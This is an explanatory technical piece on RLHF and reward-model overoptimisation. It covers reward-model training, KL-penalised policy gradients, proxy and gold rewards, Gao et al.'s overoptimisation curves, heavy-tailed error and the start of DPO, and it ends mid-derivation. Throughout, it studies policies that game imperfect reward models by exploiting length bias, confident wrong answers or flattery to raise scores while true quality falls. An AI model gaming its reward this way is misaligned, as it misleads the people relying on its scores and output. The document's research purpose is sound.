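# Overfitting to an imperfect reward model: what variance reduction and slow convergence change

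## Learning from a reward model: the training loop and its terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write down a rule for it, such as summarising a report or replying tactfully to a complaint. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers that this network rates highly. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one of several stages in turning a raw language model into a usable one, alongside reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

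The reward model is imperfect because it learns from a limited number of comparisons by people who often disagree. A language model can therefore raise its score without giving better answers. With enough training, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Most accounts of the method start from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built on GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 prompts, and this produced a starting policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over answers, where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. A language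 model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Next, contractors compared answers to about 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine answers per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Two contractors agreed on a pair about 73% of the time, so much of the disagreement in such data comes from the people, and modelling cannot remove it.

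The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's own parameters. To connect this number to the comparisons, researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired contests. It sets the probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ at

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

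Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. When the preferred answer leads by 1, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss; when it trails by 1, the pair adds 1.31. Only differences between scores enter the formula. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, which is why Ouyang and colleagues were free to shift the scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

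In the last stage, people no longer judge the answers. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the changed policy. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts in this stage, none of them with human labels. The reward model can be refitted on new comparisons of the changed policy's answers, but most of their comparison data came from policies trained only by imitation. Their reward model was therefore trained mainly on the kind of answer the policy gave before reinforcement learning began.

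### What the training maximises, and how

The usual objective has two parts, the expected score and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the training prompts, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that the current policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when the current policy often gives answers that the starting policy almost never gave. Researchers call it the KL distance, although Lambert points out that it lacks the formal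 properties of a distance (swapping the two policies changes its value).

The penalty limits how far a scoring mistake can carry the policy, and the limit is easy to work out. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the policy that maximises the objective exactly:

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

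Suppose the reward model scores one answer 0.5 too high and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of that answer against any correctly scored one are $e^{5}$ (about 148) times what they should be. A larger $\beta$ shrinks this factor, but it shrinks the gain from correct scores in the same way. According to Lambert, many training runs on problems with checkable answers now omit the KL penalty. The KL distance is still useful there for measuring how far the policy has moved.

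No one can compute the expected score directly, because the number of possible answers is astronomically large. Policy-gradient methods estimate its slope from samples. The expected score for a prompt is the sum of $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r_\phi(x,y)$ over all answers, and only the first factor depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient becomes an average over the policy's own answers:

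$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes answer $y$ more likely, and the score sets how far to move along it and whether to move forwards or backwards. In practice, the optimiser draws a batch of answers, multiplies this term by the score for each one and takes the mean. Subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each answer's score includes the KL penalty in the same formula. Most working algorithms add refinements, most importantly a baseline, which is a reference value they subtract from the reward.

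The policy update uses an answer's score but not the reason for it, so an answer that scores 0.9 for being correct gets the same weight as one that scores 0.9 for being long and confident.

### Proxy reward, true reward and the gold model

Training maximises the proxy reward, a score that stands in for the quality of an answer, called the true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the usual assumption that an unknown function encodes what people want and that the preference data reflect it, with the hope that raising the proxy reward will also raise the true reward. The standard check on a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as people do. When Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from 72.4%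 of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6%.

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs doesn't directly show how true quality changes during training. Tracking that change means measuring true reward repeatedly for many reward models, and because the differences are often small, human judges would have to provide a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted much smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score stands in for true reward and is easy to compute at any point in the run.

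The method is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with up to 300,000 comparisons drawn from 1,000 prompts. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so their proxies were never trained on inconsistent labels. Aouad and colleagues also ran versions with random labels drawn from the Bradley–Terry formula, and this difference affects how to read the results.

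Experiments with a gold model can measure what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect copy of a known standard, but not how far that standard departs from what people want, for instance when labellers pick answers that merely look right. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models tend to resemble one another, so the results might not carry over to human judges. If the gold and proxy models both reward flattery, for example, the gold score will not fall when the policy learns to flatter, so experiments of this kind probably understate the damage.

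### Three problems that go by the name of overfitting

**Reward-model overfitting** happens before policy training begins. The reward model fits chance features of its finite set of comparisons and so predicts new comparisons less well. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs together, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Training for only one pass remains the common practice.

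*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a small example of how this can ruin the policy later. In it, three possible answers have true rewards 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first with the second a thousand times, but the first with the third only once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the third answer wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, raising its score always lowers the loss, so a fully fitted reward model puts it infinitely far ahead. A policy that maximises the score then chooses the third answer, whose true reward is 0. Zhu and colleagues treat comparisons with too little data as the root cause of both reward-model overfitting and the later loss of true reward. That seems too strong as a general claim, since a reward model can also be too small to represent people's preferences, however much data it gets.

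**Overfitting to the training prompts** is a fault of the policy, which does well on the prompts it trained on and less well on new ones. It can occur even when every score is correct. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports a case from training on checkable answers, which uses no learned reward model. A standard policy-gradient method earned much higher training rewards than a variant that periodically reduced the weight changes to their strongest single component, but the two performed nearly the same on test problems. Sampling more answers to the same prompts is a poor remedy. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error that comes from working with $n$ prompts and $m$ answers to each. One part of the bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{nm}$, but the other shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$,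 regardless of $m$.

**Overoptimisation** means that further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which performance on the same task differs between old and new data. In overoptimisation, the measure itself is imperfect, so a policy can get a high proxy reward even on prompts it has never seen. Tests that use the proxy will therefore miss the problem, and only people or a gold model can reveal it.

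Tests of the reward model can miss it too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, defines a "reward-model generalization gap" as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training data and on the optimised policy's answers. Tang and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the proxy and true objectives differ by at most the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution, times a factor that grows as the policy's answers move away from that distribution. With an error of 0.05, the bound allows a difference of about 0.05 when the factor is near 1, but 0.5, half the entire scale, when the factor is 10.

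### Two quantities called variance

The word "variance" also has two uses in this field, and Razin and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing them. Gradient variance is how much the estimated update differs from one random batch of answers to the next. Reward variance is how much the proxy reward differs among the policy's answers to a single prompt. A bigger batch lowers gradient variance but doesn't change reward variance, which depends only on the policy, the prompt and the reward model.

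Gradient variance can be well above zero even when reward variance is zero. Suppose every answer to some prompt scores exactly 0.5. The true gradient is then zero, because making one answer more likely than another doesn't change the expected reward. But the basic estimate from one sampled answer is $0.5\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which points in a different direction for each answer drawn. This variation is all noise, and subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward removes it completely.

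"Variance reduction" always refers to gradient variance, and its effect on a flawed reward follows from the update formula. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, $r_\phi = r^\star + e$. The expected update then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r^\star\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[e\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big].$$

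An update computed from a sampled batch is the expected update plus sampling noise. A well-chosen baseline reduces the noise without changing the expected contribution of either the true reward or the reward model's error, so the policy needs fewer samples to learn both what the reward model gets right and what it gets wrong. If variance reduction makes training follow the reward model more closely, does that help or hurt when the reward model is wrong?

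## Which reward-model errors a policy learns to exploit

Whether following the reward model more closely helps or hurts depends mostly on whether its errors repeat when it scores the same answer again. Some errors vary each time and cancel in the long run. When an error repeats, the policy receives the same undeserved reward each time it gives that answer.

A reward model can make four kinds of error, which behave differently in training. Fresh noise is random error that changes each time the reward model scores an answer. Finite preference data leave fixed errors, which vary haphazardly between answers but stay the same whenever the model scores the same answer. Systematic bias is a fixed error that follows some feature, such as length or format, across many answers. Distance error is small on answers like those people labelled and grows as the policy moves away from them. Averaging over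 more samples or more training steps removes only fresh noise.

### What averaging removes

A learned reward model normally adds no fresh noise, because it gives the same answer the same score every time. Fresh noise enters when the source of the score varies, for example when a different person rates the answer each time. Suppose each scoring adds a fresh error with mean zero and variance 1. The average error over $m$ scorings of one answer then has variance $1/m$, so 100 scorings reduce its typical size from 1 to 0.1. Policy training averages out noise in much the same way, since each update pools many scored answers and later updates pool more. The noise makes single updates less accurate but does not change their expected value.

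A fixed reward-model error adds to the expected gradient, and a bigger batch makes the estimate of its contribution more accurate without shrinking it. Errors on unrelated answers can partly cancel in the expected gradient if they push the parameters in conflicting directions. Training then moves the parameters in whatever consistent direction remains.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings to measure fixed errors, which each model would repeat for as long as a policy trained on it. On a scale from 1 to 20, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer ranged from 3.81 on chat prompts to 5.14 on safety prompts, a standard deviation of about 2. Part of this variance is a harmless constant offset between models. The preferred answer's lead over the rejected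 one varied less, with a mean variance of 2.37 on chat and 0.09 on reasoning. The experiment probably understates the problem, because all ten models learned from the same comparisons and any errors they shared didn't show up as disagreement.

### The best of 100 answers

In a simple example, a policy gives 100 answers to one prompt. Their true quality follows a standard normal distribution, the reward model's error on each answer is an independent standard normal, and the proxy score is true quality plus error. Best-of-$n$ sampling, with $n = 100$, keeps the answer with the highest proxy score.

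The largest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average. The proxy scores have variance 2, so the winner's expected score is $\sqrt{2}\times 2.51 = 3.55$. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of such a score is real. For normal quality $X$ and independent normal error $Z$, both with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

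When quality and error have equal variances, half of the winning score is quality (1.77) and half is error. The errors of all 100 answers average about zero, but picking a high score also tends to pick a high error. Choosing by true quality would give an answer with a quality of 2.51.

Choosing answers by their average score over repeated scorings soon becomes nearly as good as choosing by true quality if the reward model's error is redrawn each time, but rescoring changes nothing if the error is fixed.

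| Scorings per answer | Redrawn error: winner's score | Redrawn error: true quality | Fixed error: winner's score | Fixed error: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 16 | 2.58 | 2.43 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 2.50 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

When half of the error variance is fixed and half is fresh, no amount of rescoring lifts the winner's quality above 2.05.

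In this example, policy training splits its gains between quality and error in the same way as picking one answer out of 100. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$, which raises average quality and average error by the same amount, $1/\beta$.

Gao and colleagues give a real example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among the first 10 answers, the proxy model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and that answer's gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, the one it scored highest described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the proxy's top choice among 30,000 answers, a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55.

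### Answers that labellers rarely compared

Errors from finite data are largest where there are the fewest comparisons. In the three-answer example from Zhu and colleagues, a worthless answer won its only comparison by chance and received an infinite score because it had no recorded losses. With five comparisons instead of one, its chance of winning every time would drop from 27% to about 0.14%.

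A single comparison can just as easily push an answer's score far too low, but that usually matters less than pushing it too high. The whole policy shifts toward an overrated answer, while it stops producing an underrated one, which does harm only if that answer was among the best.

Zhu and colleagues extend the example to a theorem about finite datasets. For every number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-answer problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, a fully fitted reward model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds the true reward's loss by an arbitrarily large amount. In the construction, each comparison has a $1/n$ chance of pairing the first and third answers. The probability that they are compared exactly once is at least 0.36, and the third answer is then preferred at least 26% of the time, which gives the bound of about 0.09. With the same probability, a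 policy that maximises the fitted score gets 1 less true reward than the best answer, which is the full gap between the best answer and the others.

The problem changes with $n$, so the theorem doesn't contradict the standard result that fitted rewards converge to the true ones as data grow on a fixed problem. The construction resembles language model training, where the possible answers far outnumber the comparisons. Zhu and colleagues say that adding more answers to the construction brings the probability of failure close to 1.

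The same example helps explain why training a reward model for only one pass works well. After one gradient step from equal scores, an answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its defeats. The first answer wins about 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with the second, so its margin is more than 460, while the third answer's margin can't exceed 1.

Iterative Data Smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, keeps this protection while training for longer. Each comparison starts with a hard label $\ell$, which is 1 if the first answer of the pair won and 0 if it lost. After each pass, the method mixes the label with the reward model's current prediction:

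$$\ell_{\text{new}} = (1-\eta)\,\ell_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the labels move. For a pair with many comparisons, the scores settle near the observed win rate before the labels have changed much. For a pair with one comparison, the scores hardly move, the prediction stays near one half, and the label drifts there too. By then the data give no reason to separate the two answers, so their scores stay close together.

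The method relies on this difference in speed. It converges only when all answers have the same score, so running it for too long would erase everything the reward model had learned. Zhu and colleagues also tried a variant that can converge to the true rewards, but it did worse in preliminary experiments.

They tested the main version in a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 answers. Ordinary fitting overfit and produced a policy whose true reward fell, while smoothing led to the best answer, though they ran only one random seed. They then trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of chat answers, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold model, and optimised a 125-million-parameter policy against them. The gold score began to fall within a few thousand steps under ordinary fitting but kept rising under smoothing. On a second dataset, made up of summaries,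 ordinary fitting barely hurt the reward model's test accuracy, but the policies from the two methods still differed clearly in gold score.

Zhu and colleagues allow that bias, as well as variance in the preference data, may contribute to overoptimisation. Their experiments could not settle this because the gold model that supplied the labels also judged the policies, so any bias in its preferences counted as true quality.

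### Biases that more data do not remove

Current reward models have systematic biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, four at or near the state of the art, on grade-school maths problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded correct answer almost three times as long. One older model did no better than chance on the concise answers but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, sometimes made the opposite error, ranking a wrong answer above a long correct one. In a separate test on knowledge and reasoning questions, all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was confident than when it expressed doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

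A policy easily learns to exploit a bias that is consistent across prompts. If the reward model overrates long answers, long answers to thousands of unrelated prompts all push the parameters in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) trained policies on a reward that measured only length and reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF normally brought over imitation training.

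Collecting more comparisons of the same sort doesn't help much. If the longer answers in a dataset are usually the better ones, a reward model that measures length fits the comparisons almost as well as one that measures quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that this ambiguity persists at any sample size. Raters can also introduce bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in their judgements, caused by their state while they work, can pass into the reward model and then into the policy. Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors on which they disagree but leaves the errors they share, which is why Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, still saw policies exploit the average.

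Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a leading reward model, with and without a penalty on length. Without the penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and factual accuracy stayed at their starting levels. With the penalty, the answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice scores did not change, so multiple-choice tests alone would not have revealed these problems.

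### Errors far from the labelled answers

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimisation to the policy moving away from the labelled answers. A reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers may not converge to the correct one for the updated policy, however many of those answers people label.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the labelled answers cover a policy with the coverage coefficient

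$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coverage coefficient equals 1 when the trained policy matches the starting one and grows when the trained policy favours answers that were rare in the labelled data. The KL distance uses the logarithm of the same probability ratio, so it grows far less. Suppose the trained policy gives 1% of its probability to an answer that the starting policy gave once in a million tries, and otherwise stays the same. The coverage coefficient rises from 1 to about 101, but the KL distance only from 0 to 0.08. A KL penalty therefore does little to discourage the policy from moving towards answers on which the reward model has almost no data.

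Errors on rare answers are not always dangerous, however. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which answers gain probability under policy-gradient training, using simplified policies and exact gradients. Each answer has a logit $z_y$, a number that the policy converts into a probability. When answers share no features, the logit changes at the rate

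$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r_\phi(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. An answer with a score below the average loses ground, so an error that leaves it there does little harm unless the answer was the best one available. An error on a very improbable answer also does little at first, because the factor $\pi(y)$ is tiny.

Some errors speed up learning. In one simulation, the best answer had a true reward of 1, a mediocre but initially more likely answer had 0.8, and all the others had −1. A policy trained on the true reward got stuck on the mediocre answer for a long time. When the proxy reward wrongly gave that answer −1, the policy learned the best answer without getting stuck.

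This classification is hard to apply to real reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each and adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that are unlikely to do harm according to their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

The guarantee about improbable answers weakens quickly as training continues. It bounds how far a policy trained on the wrong scores can end up from one trained on the right scores. To guarantee a difference within 1% in a typical case, the wrongly scored answers must start with a combined probability below about one in a million for a training time of 1, and below one in 24 billion for a training time of 2. The bound is cautious, and real policies may tolerate higher probabilities. But answers from a language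 model share features, so rewarding fairly long answers also makes very long ones more likely, including some that the starting policy almost never wrote. An error on those answers can therefore become important later in training even if it was negligible at first.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The best-of-100 example assumed normal errors, which are very rarely extreme. An error is heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can't reliably contain heavy-tailed errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

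The policy constructed in the proof is nearly the same as the original, but a tiny amount of probability moves onto answers with enormous errors. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Giving 1% of the policy's probability to answers with errors above 1,000 raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL distance of 0.15. Giving 0.001% to answers with errors above a million produces the same gain at a KL distance of 0.0003, and the true quality of the other 99.999% does not change. If the error were standard normal, a gain of 15 would require a KL distance of at least 112.5.

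Strong selection has the same problem. Kwa and colleagues consider answers whose proxy score exceeds some threshold. They assume that the score's error is independent of quality and that quality has no upper limit. As the threshold rises, average quality grows without limit if the error has sufficiently light tails. But if the error's tail is much heavier than that of quality, average quality eventually returns to its level before selection, because an extreme score then most likely comes from an extreme error.

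Learned reward models seem to be less exposed to this than the theorem might suggest. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. Tests on 30,000 sequences of random tokens gave a similar result for a smaller reward model but were ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for token strings with very high scores. Giving 1% of the policy's probability to the best string they found would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL distance of 13. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings, and both reward models were small by current standards. The theorem also leaves open whether training would find the disastrous policies that it proves exist near the starting one.

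### When true reward falls and when only the gap widens

In the best-of-100 example, stronger selection never makes the chosen answer worse on average. Increasing the number of answers from 100 to 10,000 raises the winner's proxy score from 3.55 to 5.45 and its true quality from 1.77 to 2.72. The gap between the two widens by almost 1, so the score becomes more misleading even as the answer improves. Gao and colleagues note that if independent normal error were the only problem, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score. In their experiments the gold score eventually fell, so there must have been another problem.

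The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives a precise condition for a fall. Let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. For a single prompt, differentiating the average true reward of this policy gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}[r^\star] = \mathrm{Cov}(r^\star, r_\phi) = \mathrm{Var}(r^\star) + \mathrm{Cov}(r^\star, e),$$

with the variance and covariances taken over the current policy's answers. The average proxy reward meanwhile rises at the rate $\mathrm{Var}(r_\phi)$, which is never negative. True reward therefore falls only when the reward model overrates the worse answers, and by enough for the negative covariance to outweigh the variance in quality. Error that is unrelated to quality has zero covariance with it and only widens the gap.

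Answer length is one example of how the covariance can change sign during training. Suppose the quality of an answer of $L$ hundred words is $L - L^2/8$, and people labelled only answers of 100 to 300 words. Longer answers are always better within that range, so a reward model that scores only length ranks every labelled pair correctly. As optimisation lengthens the answers, quality rises from 1.5 at 200 words to 2 at 400, then falls to 1.5 at 600 and zero at 800, while the proxy reward keeps rising.

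A policy can also exploit errors that average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad answers but noisy for middling ones. Strong selection on that proxy picks mostly middling answers that noise has scored too high.

Gao and colleagues think the falls in their experiments came mainly from answers outside the reward model's training distribution, as in the length example. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar view for a different reason. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and light-tailed error that is independent of quality should not lower true reward, so they suspect that error and quality are related. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

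## How true quality rises and falls under best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning and direct preference training

A reward model that scores unfamiliar answers inaccurately can still guide training well for a while. How much the policy's true reward rises before it starts to fall depends on the optimiser, the size of the reward model and the number of comparisons used to train that model. Gao and colleagues measured the effects of all three in 2022, and later studies still plot their results the same way.

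### The curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy in two ways. The first was best-of-$n$ sampling, which does not change the policy's parameters. The second was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much the policy changes in one update. They set the KL penalty to zero in most PPO runs.

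They plotted the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, the KL distance grows with the square of the change, so a gain proportional to the change appears as a straight line in $d$. For best-of-$n$, they calculated the KL distance from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 3.6 for $n = 100$, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

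Under both methods the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, but the curves had different shapes:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The starting policy's gold score counts as zero. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and reward model, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Under best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, so the fall is more gradual.

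Gao and colleagues chose these formulas after trying several on their data, so a close fit to the same data is weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-$n$ formula is stronger, because they chose it using results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold near the start, where its slope is infinite.

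Larger proxies gave higher peaks in true quality, and the coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ decreased as the proxy grew. If true quality falls mainly because of unfamiliar answers, as Gao and colleagues think, larger reward models helped mainly by judging those answers better.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons instead of one left the gold score unchanged, while one pass through 8,000 improved it substantially. Policy size mattered less than they had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold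 scores. They tested only these two policy sizes.

### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

True quality peaked and began to fall at a much smaller KL distance under best-of-$n$ than under reinforcement learning, partly because best-of-$n$ gets nearly the most proxy reward that any method could at the same KL. If proxy scores are normally distributed, picking the best of 100 answers gains 2.51 standard deviations at a KL distance of 3.6. The most that any policy can gain at that distance is $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ standard deviations, or 2.69, so best-of-100 achieves 93% of the maximum. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves more generally that, for a simplified language model, the best-of-$n$ distribution approaches the KL-constrained optimum in the limit.

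Each PPO step updates the policy produced by the previous step. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth can come from changes in wording that don't raise either reward model's score.

The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal KL. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first but later reached a higher peak gold score. Someone who compared the methods only at equal KL would conclude that best-of-$n$ was far more efficient and miss that reinforcement learning eventually produced the better policy.

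The formula for the best-of-$n$ KL distance gives only an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) constructs cases in which the bound is far too high. In one, there are five possible answers, of which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. With $n = 100$, the formula gives 3.6, but the true distance is about 1.4, because the procedure nearly always returns the second-best answer. The formula is exact when no two sampled answers are the same, so it is probably close for long answers and worse for short factual ones.

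### What the KL penalty did to the gold score

Gao and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL distance. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller distance, so its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early.

At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them, so they left the penalty out of their other runs. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows movement away from the starting policy, and it seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

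*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested periodic resets, which replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. Resets gave better results than either a weaker fixed penalty or one that shrank in stages. Training for more steps between resets improved the trade-off between KL distance and gold score. KL penalties therefore don't all have to follow the curve that Gao and colleagues found.

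### Direct preference training has the same hump

Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the formula for the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $\beta$ is again the strength of the penalty. The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Substituting this reward into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

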